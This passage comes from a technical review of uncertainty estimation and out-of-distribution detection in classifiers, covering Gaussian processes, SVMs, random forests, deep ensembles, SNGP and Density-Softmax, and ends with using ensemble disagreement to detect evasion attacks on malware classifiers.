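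The RBF SVM's entropies in 2013 were almost constant, with a standard deviation across images below 0.03 on three of the signs. An RBF SVM behaves this way far from its support vectors, where only the bias w₀ affects its output. If that happened here, the entropy of about 0.3 could easily have been higher or lower.

A constant entropy of 0.3 can still be a good warning signal. Suppose all the familiar signs have entropies below 0.2. A threshold of 0.25 would then separate them perfectly from unseen signs with an entropy of 0.3, giving an AUROC of 1. A Gaussian process whose entropies have a higher mean but more spread could have a lower AUROC.

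Grimmett and colleagues report that all the classifiers were confident on the two familiar signs, and they show histograms of the entropies. But they don't calculate an AUROC or any other measure of how well entropy separates familiar from unseen signs. The test therefore shows that the multi-discriminant classifiers were less confident on unseen signs, which matters if a robot acts directly on the probabilities, but it doesn't show that they were better at detecting those signs.

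### Detecting traffic lights, pedestrians and cars

In a detection task, the negative class is "background", which means everything except the object of interest. No training set can cover all possible backgrounds, so some test images will be unlike any in the training data. Grimmett and colleagues used three public data sets:

| Data set | Training images (object / background) | Test images (object / background) |
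|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights in Paris | 250 / 500 | 1,000 / 2,500 |
| Daimler pedestrians | 250 / 500 | 8,000 / 16,000 |
| KITTI cars in a German city | 200 / 500 | 2,000 / 5,000 |

The training sets were deliberately small, because confident mistakes are rare and a larger training set would make them rarer still. A robot that runs for years would still eventually make some. The training and test sets also used physically different traffic lights. The traffic light features were again patch matches, while those for pedestrians and cars summarised the directions of edges in each part of the image.

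Conventional scores separated most of the classifiers only slightly. The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, with 1 as the best value:

| Classifier | Traffic lights | Pedestrians | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVM | 0.954 | 0.911 | 0.790 |
| RBF Gaussian process | 0.950 | 0.913 | 0.790 |
| Linear Gaussian process | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.758 |
| RBF SVM | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.790 |
| Linear SVM | 0.938 | 0.903 | 0.757 |
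| LogitBoost | 0.942 | 0.869 | 0.747 |
| Random forest | 0.946 | 0.744 | 0.682 |

Grimmett and colleagues tested introspection by accepting only classifications with entropy below a threshold, then counting the correct and incorrect ones as they raised the threshold. The SVMs and LogitBoost accumulated mistakes at low thresholds, so they were confident in some of their mistakes. The Gaussian process classifiers were highly uncertain when they made most of their mistakes, especially on traffic lights and pedestrians. But they were also less certain when they were right, so at a strict threshold a robot would have to pass more correct classifications to a person.

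The forest's probabilities were rarely far from 0.5, whether it was right or wrong. Grimmett and colleagues call it under-confident, since its precision and recall were reasonable. Calling its recall reasonable seems generous for pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.5, its recall was only 60%, compared with 87% for the IVM, and it missed about 3,200 of the 8,000 pedestrians, three times as many.

A second measure is the share of a classifier's mistakes whose probabilities fall within a window around 0.5. For a window from 0.4 to 0.6, for example, a mistake with a probability of 0.45 counts and one with 0.05 doesn't. As the window widened, it captured the multi-discriminant classifiers' mistakes sooner than the others', and the forest did best. But this measure ignores correct answers, so a classifier that always gives a probability between 0.49 and 0.51 would score almost perfectly even though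 its confidence would be useless. Grimmett and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier which is uncertain about every decision doesn't provide enough information to judge its introspection.

### Stop or go

A robot ultimately has to turn a probability into an action. Under the expected-cost rule, it chooses the action a with the lowest value of

L(a) = Σ L(a, Cᵢ) p(Cᵢ)

where p(Cᵢ) is the probability of state Cᵢ and L(a, Cᵢ) is the cost of taking action a in that state.

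In the experiment, the two states are "object in the way" and "clear", and the two actions are "stop" and "go". Correct decisions cost nothing. Stopping when the way is clear costs 1, and going when there is an object costs R. If p is the probability of an object, going has an expected cost of R·p and stopping has one of 1 − p. The robot should therefore go only if

p < 1 / (1 + R)

The threshold is 0.5 when R = 1 and falls to 0.25 when R = 3, so the robot stops more often. Grimmett and colleagues note that the order of severity is reversed for automatic emergency braking, where an unnecessary emergency stop is worse than a missed chance to brake.

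R ranged from 1 to 10 million. At the highest value, the robot goes only if the probability of an object is below about 1 in 10 million. A few hundred training images can hardly justify such a low probability, so any classifier that outputs one is probably overconfident. At high R, a single confident miss also adds a larger penalty than all the unnecessary stops combined. On the car data, a robot that always stops receives a total penalty of 5,000, while one missed car at the highest R adds 10 million.

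A chart on the first page of the original paper shows 44 catastrophic decisions by the linear SVM, 17 by the RBF SVM, 10 by LogitBoost and none by the four multi-discriminant classifiers. Grimmett and colleagues concluded that classifiers that average over models make better decisions and would cause fewer catastrophic accidents, even when their F1 scores are worse.

### The corrigendum

Grimmett and colleagues later found a fault in the SVMs' calibration and published a corrigendum. Because of the limits they had set for the optimisation, the SVMs never returned probabilities between a tiny value (less than 1 in a million) and 0.0025. Some outputs that belonged in this range ended up below it.

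This fault can change the robot's decision under the expected-cost rule. Suppose a pedestrian is present, the SVM should give that class a probability of 0.001, and R is 10,000. Going then has an expected cost of 10, and stopping has an expected cost of about 1, so the robot should stop. If the fault lowers the probability to 0.0000005, the expected cost of going falls to 0.005, and the robot goes, incurring a cost of 10,000. The original experiment counted such errors against the SVMs, although the calibration software's settings were partly responsible.

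Grimmett and colleagues changed the limits and repeated the experiment with ten runs per data set. The SVMs improved, particularly the RBF one, but problems remained:

- On traffic lights, the linear SVM still had higher costs than every classifier except LogitBoost.
- On pedestrians, both SVMs still made bad decisions, though less catastrophic ones than before.
- On cars, the linear SVM made the same bad decisions as before, and the additional runs revealed catastrophic decisions by the linear Gaussian process too.

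They report that each of the "three linear classifiers" made catastrophic decisions on at least one data set. The third is presumably LogitBoost, although a sum of trees isn't linear in the features. The linear Gaussian process's failure is especially informative because this classifier averages over infinitely many discriminants. Nearly all of those discriminants may have agreed on the cars it missed, though the corrigendum doesn't include a test of this.

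The forest avoided high-penalty mistakes only by being uncertain about all its decisions. With 500 trees, the smallest nonzero probability it can give is 1/500, so once R exceeds 499, a robot using the forest goes only if no tree votes for an object. An untrained classifier that outputs 0.5 for every image would also avoid these mistakes, because a robot using it would never go at these values of R.

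Grimmett and colleagues simulated two idealised classifiers for comparison, each wrong 25% of the time. The "uniform" one is equally likely to be wrong at any level of confidence, while the "optimal" one makes mistakes only when its probability is near 0.5. The optimal classifier's total cost was no higher than the uniform one's at any value of R, which confirms that the confidence at which mistakes occur matters even when the error rate is the same. Most of the real classifiers fell between the two, with the Gaussian processes closest to optimal and the linear SVM and LogitBoost closer to uniform.

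The authors then withdrew their claim about decisions. They concluded that no real classifier consistently avoided catastrophic outcomes on all three data sets, and that the differences in introspection were too small to affect decisions consistently. They mentioned the calibration method and the choice of kernel as possible influences that the experiment hadn't controlled for.

The results for the unseen signs still hold. A probability of 0.0025 has a normalised entropy of 0.025, so moving outputs from that range towards 0 can't have lowered an SVM's mean entropy by more than 0.025, whereas the gap between the RBF SVM and the Gaussian processes was about 0.2. The multi-discriminant classifiers also still made their mistakes with higher uncertainty in the repeated window test, although the car data remained the hardest. The corrigendum describes the Gaussian processes as only "slightly more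 introspective" than the SVMs, which seems about right.

### Related tests

Introspection may still help with other decisions, such as choosing which images a person should label. Triebel and colleagues, who include the same four researchers, tested this on the Paris traffic lights. An IVM and an SVM started with the same training data, and each picked ten more images from a batch of 1,000. The researchers then trained a new IVM and a new SVM on each enlarged set. Over 100 repetitions, both types of classifier performed better with the images the IVM chose. The SVM's improvement is good evidence that the IVM chose more useful images, since it can't come from the IVM being a better classifier. But the test used one data set and compared an averaging classifier with only one alternative.

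Evidence from outside the group is more mixed. Blair, Thompson and Robertson (2014), in *Introspective classification for pedestrian detection*, started from an accurate pedestrian detector whose confidence was unreliable. Gaussian processes were more reliable but less accurate. AdaBoost, a relative of LogitBoost, also became more reliable after Platt scaling. The same researchers later wrote that calibrated SVMs had been as reliable as Gaussian processes for pedestrians, with much less computation. This supports the suspicion that calibration explains part of the Oxford results. However, reliability on pedestrians doesn't show how the classifiers would treat an unseen class.

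They tried unseen classes a year later on sonar images of the seabed. Blair, Thompson and Robertson, in *Identifying Anomalous Objects in SAS Imagery Using Uncertainty*, trained SVMs to find cones and wedges, and then used high entropy to look for cylinders, which they had removed from the training data. They flagged a region if its normalised entropy was above 0.9 and it didn't overlap with a known object. On the first of two test sets, which had 27 views of cylinders, the results were:

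| Classifier | Cylinders found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| RBF SVM | 12 (44%) | 17 |
| Linear SVM | 24 (89%) | 2,804 |

A single discriminant per object type was therefore enough to find some unseen objects. The linear SVM found twice as many, but it raised over a hundred false alarms for each cylinder, so its uncertainty was of little practical use. The second test set had only one cylinder. Both SVMs found it, with 57 false alarms for the RBF version and 2,640 for the linear one.

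Blair and colleagues couldn't test whether averaging over discriminants would have found more cylinders or raised fewer false alarms, which is the most important comparison here. Their Gaussian process with an RBF kernel failed to learn to separate the object types at all, and they report no cylinder results for the one with a linear kernel.

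## Neural networks: ensembles and Gaussian process output layers

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function. The most common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which outputs 0 for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_c into probabilities:

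pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

With two classes, this is the sigmoid of the difference between the logits, so that difference is the discriminant f and a trained network is a single-discriminant classifier. Researchers have tried to make networks less certain about unfamiliar inputs mainly by averaging the predictions of several networks (a deep ensemble) or by replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process.

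### ReLU networks far from the data

A ReLU unit is off when its summed input is negative and on when it is positive. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function of its input. There are finitely many on/off patterns, and each pattern that occurs covers a convex region, so a point moving outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, every logit changes at a constant rate. Grefsrud and colleagues credit this argument to a 2019 paper by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf.

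Take a network with one feature and two hidden units:

f(x) = 3·max(0, x − 1) − 2·max(0, x − 2)

Suppose all the training data lie between 0 and 3. Above x = 2, both units are on and f(x) = x + 1. The probability of the positive class is 0.95 at x = 2, 0.99998 at x = 10, and within 10^-43 of 1 at x = 100. Below x = 1, both units are off and the probability is 0.5, however far x is from the data. A network can therefore stay uncertain in a direction where its discriminant is flat, but a network with hundreds of units is unlikely to have an exactly flat direction.

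Far from the data, a ReLU network behaves like a linear SVM, even if its decision boundary is curved near the data. With more than two classes, the class whose logit rises fastest as the input moves away from the data gets a probability of nearly 1.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks that have the same design and training data. The networks differ only in the random choices of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. These choices are enough to produce different networks because training can settle on many solutions that fit the data about equally well, whereas a random forest needs bootstrap samples or random feature choices to make its trees differ.

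It isn't obvious that this kind of disagreement reflects a lack of data. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested how much of a network's uncertainty comes from the random seed and how much from the particular training sample. They gave the training examples random weights, which imitates drawing a new sample, and trained an ensemble on each reweighted data set. With ten data sets and ten networks on each, that makes 100 networks. Total disagreement among them splits into two parts:

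- **The seed part** is the disagreement among networks that share a data set, averaged over the data sets.
- **The resampling part** is the disagreement among the ensembles' averaged predictions.

They also trained an ordinary deep ensemble on the original data, and compared its disagreement with the seed part:

| Task | Training examples | Resampling part relative to seed part | Ordinary ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation of the last two |
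|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The uncertainty due to seeds was about two to five times as large as the uncertainty due to resampling, and an ordinary ensemble captured most of the seed uncertainty. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they measure the larger source of uncertainty. They also suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than additional data would. That suggestion seems weaker, because reweighting the same examples doesn't show what new ones would do. New examples could also make networks with different seeds agree more. Adding members to an ensemble, as in a forest, makes the average more stable but doesn't make the members agree.

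Jain and Bates prove that, under idealised conditions, mutual information shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of training examples n grows. The result holds for every input, including those far from all the data, because it assumes that the model family contains the true rule and that the data can identify it. A Gaussian process with a linear kernel likewise becomes more certain about distant inputs as examples accumulate elsewhere. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumptions behind their proof are doubtful for neural networks.

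### When saturated networks disagree

Far out in some direction, each member's discriminant is a straight line, so its probability for the positive class goes to 0 or 1. As with the linear Gaussian process, the averaged probability approaches the fraction of members whose discriminants rise in that direction. For an ensemble of ten networks, the possible limits include:

| Members that end up on each class | Averaged probability of the positive class | Disagreement (bits) |
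|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An ensemble can be uncertain far from the data only if its members saturate on different classes. Beyond some distance, whether they do depends only on the direction. If the outermost training examples in a direction mostly belong to one class, every member that fits them has learned to favour that class there, and most will probably still favour it farther out.

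### A test with a known answer

Grefsrud and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with two features. Each point lies in a random direction from the centre, at a distance r whose distribution differs between classes. The classes overlap so much that even the best possible classifier would be right only about 74% of the time. The sparse outer tail begins at about r = 30 in data set A and about r = 20 in data set B. One test set of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs has r between 80 and 120, and another has r between 700 and 1,000. Each has 130 points spread over five directions.

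They trained six kinds of classifier on between 250 and 10,000 examples. Four use ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 200 units:

- The ordinary deep ensemble has 20 members.
- An ensemble with "conflictual loss" biases half of its members towards each class.
- Monte Carlo dropout sets random weights of one network to zero and repeats the prediction 200 times.
- Evidential deep learning trains one network to output a distribution over class probabilities.

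The others are a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates how the inputs of each class are distributed and computes the class probabilities from that. The measure of uncertainty is the standard deviation of the class probability, which is 0 when all the discriminants agree. The table summarises the results on the OOD inputs:

| Classifier | Probability of class 1 | Standard deviation |
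|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | About 1 | About 0, with one exception |
| Ensemble with conflictual loss | About 1 | About 0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | About 1 | About 0 |
| Evidential deep learning | Noisy, around 0.9, on A; about 1 on B | Mostly about 0 |
| Gaussian process | About 0.5 | High |
| Dirichlet process mixture | About 0.5 with few examples, then rising towards 1 | High |

The ensemble of 20 networks was no more cautious than a single network would have been. Varying its size from 5 to 50 made no significant difference, which makes sense if nearly all members saturate on the same class. The failure of the conflictual loss is more surprising, because it is designed to make members disagree where data are scarce. But its extra term applies at the training inputs, so nothing forces the members to disagree elsewhere.

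The networks' confidence was sometimes justified. On data set B, their probabilities in the outer tail of the ordinary test set matched the true class frequencies almost perfectly. The Gaussian process's probabilities moved towards 0.5 there, which made them less well calibrated. If the trend at the edge of the data continues, extrapolating it gives better probabilities than moving towards 0.5. But it's impossible to tell from the training data whether the trend continues. On data set A, the networks' probabilities in the tail were first too low and then too high.

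### Exceptions

The deep ensemble did have a high but very noisy standard deviation in one case, on data set A with 5,000 training examples. Grefsrud and colleagues attribute this to members whose estimates diverged, and describe it as unusual for a well-trained ensemble. Presumably, those members saturated on different classes. The researchers also varied network size, learning rate and other settings. Some combinations gave higher uncertainty on OOD inputs, but those networks tended to be less accurate on familiar ones.

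Replacing the ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1, produced another exception. This bounds the network's logits. Far enough from the training data, nearly every first-layer unit is close to −1 or 1, so the output stops changing, as it does for a forest. The networks' probabilities levelled off at around 0.8 instead of 1.

Both kinds of tanh ensemble became clearly more uncertain with distance on data set B once they had at least 1,000 training examples, but not on data set A. Even on B, the probabilities did not reach 0.5, and at r between 80 and 120 the ensembles were much less uncertain than the Gaussian process. A bounded function like tanh removes the cause of the extreme probabilities, but it doesn't make the ensemble members disagree far from the data.

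Grefsrud and colleagues also generated a data set in which both classes had the same distribution. On this set, the OOD probabilities from the ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout varied widely with the direction and the settings. Evidential deep learning could give a probability of 0.5, but with a standard deviation near 0. The Gaussian process did the same because its fitted output variance collapsed. On data set A, that variance had fallen from 1.97 with 250 examples to 1.09 with 10,000.

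Only the Dirichlet process mixture gave the desired answer for identical classes, with a probability of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29, the values expected if every class probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. But its probabilities drifted towards 1 on the other data sets, apparently because of numerical errors where the estimated densities were tiny. None of the six methods behaved as intended on all three data sets.

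The study is small, and Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from it. Its far test set is also extreme, more than 20 times as far out as the point where the tail of the data begins. But the argument about straight lines applies to any ReLU network, and the experiment confirms that an ordinary ensemble doesn't reliably avoid the problem.

### Why ensembles do better on images

Deep ensembles have a much better record on photographs. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty methods using ResNet50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet. They measured AUROC on far-OOD images of textures, plants and animals, averaged over three training runs. The deep ensemble clearly outperformed a single network, and evidential methods were among the worst.

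The advantage depended on the task. When Hofman and colleagues instead used uncertainty to reject familiar images that the classifier was likely to get wrong, the single network was highly competitive. This is consistent with ensembles measuring something a single network's confidence does not capture.

The results differ from those on the synthetic data partly because pixel values are bounded, so no photograph can be very far away in the sense of the straight-line argument. After the usual normalisation for CIFAR-10, every pixel value lies between about 2.0 standard deviations below the average and 2.1 above it. An unfamiliar image is an unusual combination of ordinary pixel values. Networks with different seeds can disagree about such combinations in many ways, just as linear Gaussian processes could disagree about unseen road signs.

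"Far-OOD" in image benchmarks therefore has little to do with the large radii in the synthetic test. An ensemble can do well on the image benchmarks and fail the synthetic test. A sensor fault that multiplies every input by 1,000 would resemble the synthetic test.

Some of the improvement may also come from ensembles being better classifiers. Hofman and colleagues found this in active learning on CIFAR-10, where the classifier chooses which images to have labelled. Ensembles did well, but even with randomly chosen images they matched a single network that used a good selection rule. Hofman and colleagues attribute most of the ensembles' advantage to their better predictions. They didn't separate the two effects for OOD detection.

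### Feature collapse

An ensemble of ten networks needs about ten times the computation of one. A method that needs less computation uses a single network to extract features and puts a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel on top. The Gaussian process's uncertainty rises with distance from the training data in the feature space.

That only helps if dissimilar inputs have dissimilar features. A network trained to predict labels can discard any information that doesn't help with the task, and different inputs may then get the same features. This is called feature collapse. In the four-point example from the first section, with positives at (1, ±1) and negatives at (−1, ±1), a hidden layer that outputs only x₁ separates the classes perfectly. But it gives the point (1, 1000) the same feature as the training example (1, 1). The distance between them in feature space is 0, so no output layer can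 distinguish them.

Liu and colleagues showed the problem on two-dimensional toy data in 2020. The uncertainty of a 12-layer network with a Gaussian process output layer still depended strongly on distance from the decision boundary, whereas a Gaussian process applied directly to the inputs became uncertain away from the data. Their solution, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), also constrains the hidden layers.

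### Keeping distances through the hidden layers

SNGP uses residual networks, in which each block adds a correction g to its own input:

h(x) = x + g(x)

If g is α-Lipschitz with α below 1, the corrections for two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most αd. The outputs are therefore between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart, so the block can't map distinct inputs to the same output. With α = 0.5, the features of (1, 1) and (1, 1000) would be at least 499.5 apart.

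These factors multiply from block to block. After B blocks, the guarantee is

(1 − α)^B · d ≤ distance between features ≤ (1 + α)^B · d

With α = 0.1 and ten blocks, the network can shrink distances to 0.35 times the original at most, or stretch them to 2.6 times. With α = 0.5, the range is 0.001 to 58 times. For deep networks the guarantee is therefore weak unless α is small, but a small α limits how much each block can transform its input.

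SNGP limits α by applying spectral normalisation to the weight matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. After every training step, the algorithm estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a bound c, scales the matrix down until the norm equals c. Users can tune c, partly because other components such as dropout and batch normalisation also rescale the corrections. If c is 1 or more, the lower guarantee no longer applies, although the normalisation may still help in practice.

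Pixel distance is a poor measure of how much two images differ in meaning, so preserving it needs some justification. Liu and colleagues argue that the upper limit keeps the features from reacting too strongly to meaningless changes in pixels, and the lower limit keeps them from ignoring meaningful ones. In *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), a group that includes three of SNGP's original authors, add that the network can still rearrange the inputs within these limits, and has an incentive to do so because it improves predictions. The argument is plausible, but the limits treat all changes of the same size alike, so they protect irrelevant differences as much as relevant ones.

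### Random Fourier features

An exact Gaussian process is impractical for 50,000 images, so SNGP approximates the RBF kernel with a fixed number D of random waves. If h is the vector of features from the last hidden layer, the new features are

Φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(−Wh + b)

The entries of W come from a standard normal distribution, and those of b are uniform between 0 and 2π. Both stay fixed after the initial draw. Liu and colleagues use D = 1,024.

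This works because, for a single random wave, the product 2·cos(w·h + b)·cos(w·h′ + b) has an average of exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between h and h′. This average is the RBF kernel with a length scale of 1. Averaging over 1,024 waves approximates the kernel with a typical error of about 0.02 to 0.03.

The logit for class k is then a weighted sum of the waves:

zₖ = Φ(h)·βₖ

Each weight in βₖ has an independent standard normal prior. The Gaussian process is now a linear model with 1,024 weights per class, applied to the waves instead of the original features. Because the waves don't die out with distance, the prior variance of the logit is about 1 everywhere.

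Using a finite number of waves still introduces some error far from the data. If the training data fully determined 100 of the 1,024 directions in the space of weights, the variance at distant inputs would average about 0.90 instead of 1. The average logit would also fluctuate around 0 instead of reaching it exactly, with a typical size equal to the length of the fitted weight vector divided by 32.

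### The posterior over the output weights

SNGP trains the hidden layers and output weights together by ordinary gradient descent, with a penalty on large weights that corresponds to the prior. This gives the most probable weights, β̂ₖ. Laplace's method then puts a bell curve around them, with a covariance matrix Σₖ whose inverse is

Σₖ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ) ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, Φᵢ is the wave vector of training example i, and pᵢₖ is the probability the network assigns to class k for that example. The sum runs over all training examples, and one pass through the data is enough to compute it. The variance of the logit at a new input is v = ΦᵀΣₖΦ.

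Each example counts in proportion to p(1 − p), so examples that the network classifies confidently reduce the variance very little. If N training examples share the same features, the variance there is about 1/(1 + N·p(1 − p)). With 1,000 examples, it falls from 1 to 0.09 when p = 0.99, but only to 0.91 when p = 0.9999, which is nearly the same as in a region without any data. A network that fits its training data very confidently can therefore lose much of the difference in variance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

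### Adjusted logits

To get a probability, SNGP averages the softmax over the bell curve for the logits. Liu and colleagues used 10 random samples for this in their experiments. The approximation from the Gaussian process section avoids sampling by dividing each logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the logit's variance. For v = 1, the divisor is only 1.18, so a logit of 5 becomes 4.24 and the probability falls from 0.993 to 0.986. With a prior variance of 1, then, averaging can't make a confident prediction uncertain. As with an exact RBF Gaussian process, any uncertainty about a distant input comes mostly from small average logits.

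To detect out-of-distribution inputs, Liu and colleagues used the Dempster-Shafer score, which, unlike the probabilities, depends on the size of the logits as well as the differences between them. They chose it because it worked better for distance-aware models.

### Results against ensembles

In 2020, Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with a deep ensemble of ten networks on three tasks. Two used photographs, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. The third used the language model BERT to sort chatbot requests into 150 categories, with 1,500 requests that fit none of them as the OOD inputs.

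The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) for detecting OOD inputs. A score that detects them perfectly has an AUPR of 1, as with AUROC, but a useless score has an AUPR equal to the fraction of test inputs that are OOD, so AUPR values from different columns aren't comparable. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Chatbot requests |
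|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 | 0.757 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 | 0.862 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 | 0.733 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 | 0.831 |
| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 | 0.880 |

SNGP beat the ensemble on every test, though by only about 0.02 on three of the five. It also beat two earlier single-network methods with distance-based or Gaussian process output layers. On the chatbot data, SNGP's AUROC was 0.969, compared with 0.897 for a single network.

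With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, neither spectral normalisation nor the Gaussian process layer alone improved on a single network, but together they raised the AUPR by 0.04 and 0.06. This fits the theory that a distance-aware output layer needs features that preserve distance. With CIFAR-10 against SVHN, however, the network with only spectral normalisation achieved most of the gain, even though its output layer isn't distance-aware, so something other than distance awareness must have contributed.

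SNGP's main practical advantage over the ensemble was speed. It took 6.3 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 38.1 for the ensemble and 3.9 for a single network. The ensemble was more accurate, correctly classifying 96.6% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and 77.9% of artificially corrupted ones, compared with 95.9% and 74.6% for SNGP.

### Criticisms of SNGP

Liu and colleagues illustrated SNGP on toy data, including an example with two flat, oval classes and a separate cluster of OOD points. In their plot, SNGP's uncertainty resembles that of a Gaussian process applied directly to the inputs. Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, repeated the test with the same kind of 12-layer network and got a less favorable result. Of the existing methods they compared, only SNGP showed any distance awareness, but its uncertainty was still 0.0 on about half of the OOD points.

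Bui and Liu measured uncertainty as 1 − 2·|p − 0.5|, where p is the class probability. Even if their 0.0 is rounded, the classifier must have given one class a probability above 0.97, so its average discriminant must have exceeded about 3.6 in size. Averaging could have done little to correct this, as the adjusted logits show. The hidden layers may have placed those points close to one of the classes, or the waves may have added up to a large logit by chance. Bui and Liu don't test either explanation. They were also promoting a rival method, and this is one toy data set, so the result shows that SNGP can fail this way but not how often it does.

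A less visual result from the same paper seems more damaging. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs from the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Bui and Liu list the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 | Calibration error on CIFAR-10.1 | Calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 89.9% | 0.064 | 0.153 |
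| SNGP | 89.7% | 0.064 | 0.078 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.2% | 0.025 | 0.087 |

SNGP was much better calibrated than a single network on artificially corrupted images, and slightly better than the ensemble. On new, natural photographs it had no advantage over a single network. These images are familiar in content, so they don't test OOD detection, but mild changes in the data are probably the most common kind after a classifier is deployed.

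The rival method, Density-Softmax, uses a single network and does not average over discriminants. It estimates how dense the training data are around an input in feature space, scales this density to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies the logits by it. A discriminant of 5 stays at 5 where the density is highest, shrinks to 0.5 where the scaled density is 0.1, and goes to 0 far from the data, so the probability falls from 0.993 to 0.62 and then to 0.5.

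Density-Softmax was uncertain about every OOD point in the two-ovals toy data, but it detected OOD photographs imperfectly, about as well as SNGP did. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its AUPR was 0.910 against SVHN and 0.804 against CIFAR-10, compared with 0.923 and 0.801 for SNGP.

Feature collapse may be part of the reason. Density-Softmax limits how far the network can stretch distances, but not how far it can shrink them, so Bui and Liu claim distance awareness only in the feature space, not for the original inputs. When they tried to check the limit on stretching, the best upper bound they could compute for the network's Lipschitz constant was 2.8 million, although the target was 1. Such bounds are usually far too high, so this doesn't show whether the training succeeded.

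Fortuin and colleagues point out another limitation of SNGP: it averages over the output weights but uses a single set of hidden layers. All of its discriminants share the same features, so if those features don't capture a difference between two inputs, the discriminants can't disagree about it. Fortuin and colleagues instead train an ensemble of SNGP-type networks that also model noise in the labels. They report that it outperformed other ensembles, but it loses the computational efficiency that made SNGP attractive.

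### Large language models

Ensembles are hardest to use with large language models, since few organisations could train ten copies of one. Hofman and colleagues therefore provide methods for these models that use repeated answers from a single model. One of them, semantic entropy, samples several responses to the same prompt, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. If eight of ten responses mean one thing and two mean another, the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits.

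Semantic entropy measures total uncertainty, not disagreement among discriminants. All the responses come from one set of weights, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of 0, even if another model trained on the same text would have answered differently. Hofman and colleagues also include input clarification, which splits the total into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

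Distance-based output layers take less computation to add. Bui and Liu note that their density model and the final layer can be trained on top of an existing network without changing its hidden layers, and they list large pre-trained models as future work. A Gaussian process layer could be added in the same way. Spectral normalisation is harder to add afterwards because it constrains the hidden layers during training. If a pre-trained model already gives two unlike inputs the same features, a new output layer cannot distinguish them.

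## Disagreement as a detector of evasion attacks

Nobody chose the unseen road signs and sonar objects in earlier sections to fool a classifier. In an evasion attack, someone takes an input that the classifier would label correctly, such as a file containing malware, and alters it until the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. An attacker can try many alterations and keep the best one, so a detector's success rate on accidental OOD inputs is a poor guide to how well it will detect attacks.

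Suppose a detector flags 99% of unfamiliar inputs. An input that is unfamiliar by accident has a 1% chance of getting past it, but an attacker who can test 500 independent variations has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of getting at least one past.

But attackers can't choose just any input, because malware still has to run and an altered image usually has to look unchanged to a person. The two-feature random forest from earlier shows why these limits matter. Half of its trees split on x₁ and half on x₂. If an attacker wants a class A input at (0.1, 0.1) to pass as class B but can only change x₁, at most half of the trees will vote for B, and their disagreement with the rest reveals the attack. An attacker who can change both features can move the input to (0.9, 0.9), where every tree votes for B.

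### Mutual agreement analysis

In 2016, Smutz and Stavrou, in *When a Tree Falls*, proposed using conflicting votes to catch malware that has been disguised to evade a classifier. If v is the fraction of an ensemble's members that vote "malicious", their mutual agreement is

A = 2·|v − 0.5|

A is 1 when the vote is unanimous and 0 when it is evenly split. If A is below a threshold, normally 50%, the detector outputs "uncertain" instead of "benign" or "malicious". With a 50% threshold, this happens when v is between 25% and 75%. For fully grown trees, where each tree's vote is all or nothing, this is the same as flagging inputs with more than about 0.81 bits of disagreement.

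In forests, disagreement among members doesn't always increase with distance from the training data, as the earlier example showed. Smutz and Stavrou argue that it does, because members extrapolate differently, but the method more likely works because a disguised file is an unfamiliar combination of malicious and harmless features.

The main test in *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2015) used PDFrate, a random forest that looks for malicious PDF documents using 202 features, such as the number of JavaScript objects in the file. The forest has 1,000 trees and considers 42 features at each split. Smutz and Stavrou compared two versions of it, one using the public Contagio collection of 10,000 documents, half of them malicious, and the other using a private university collection of over 100,000.

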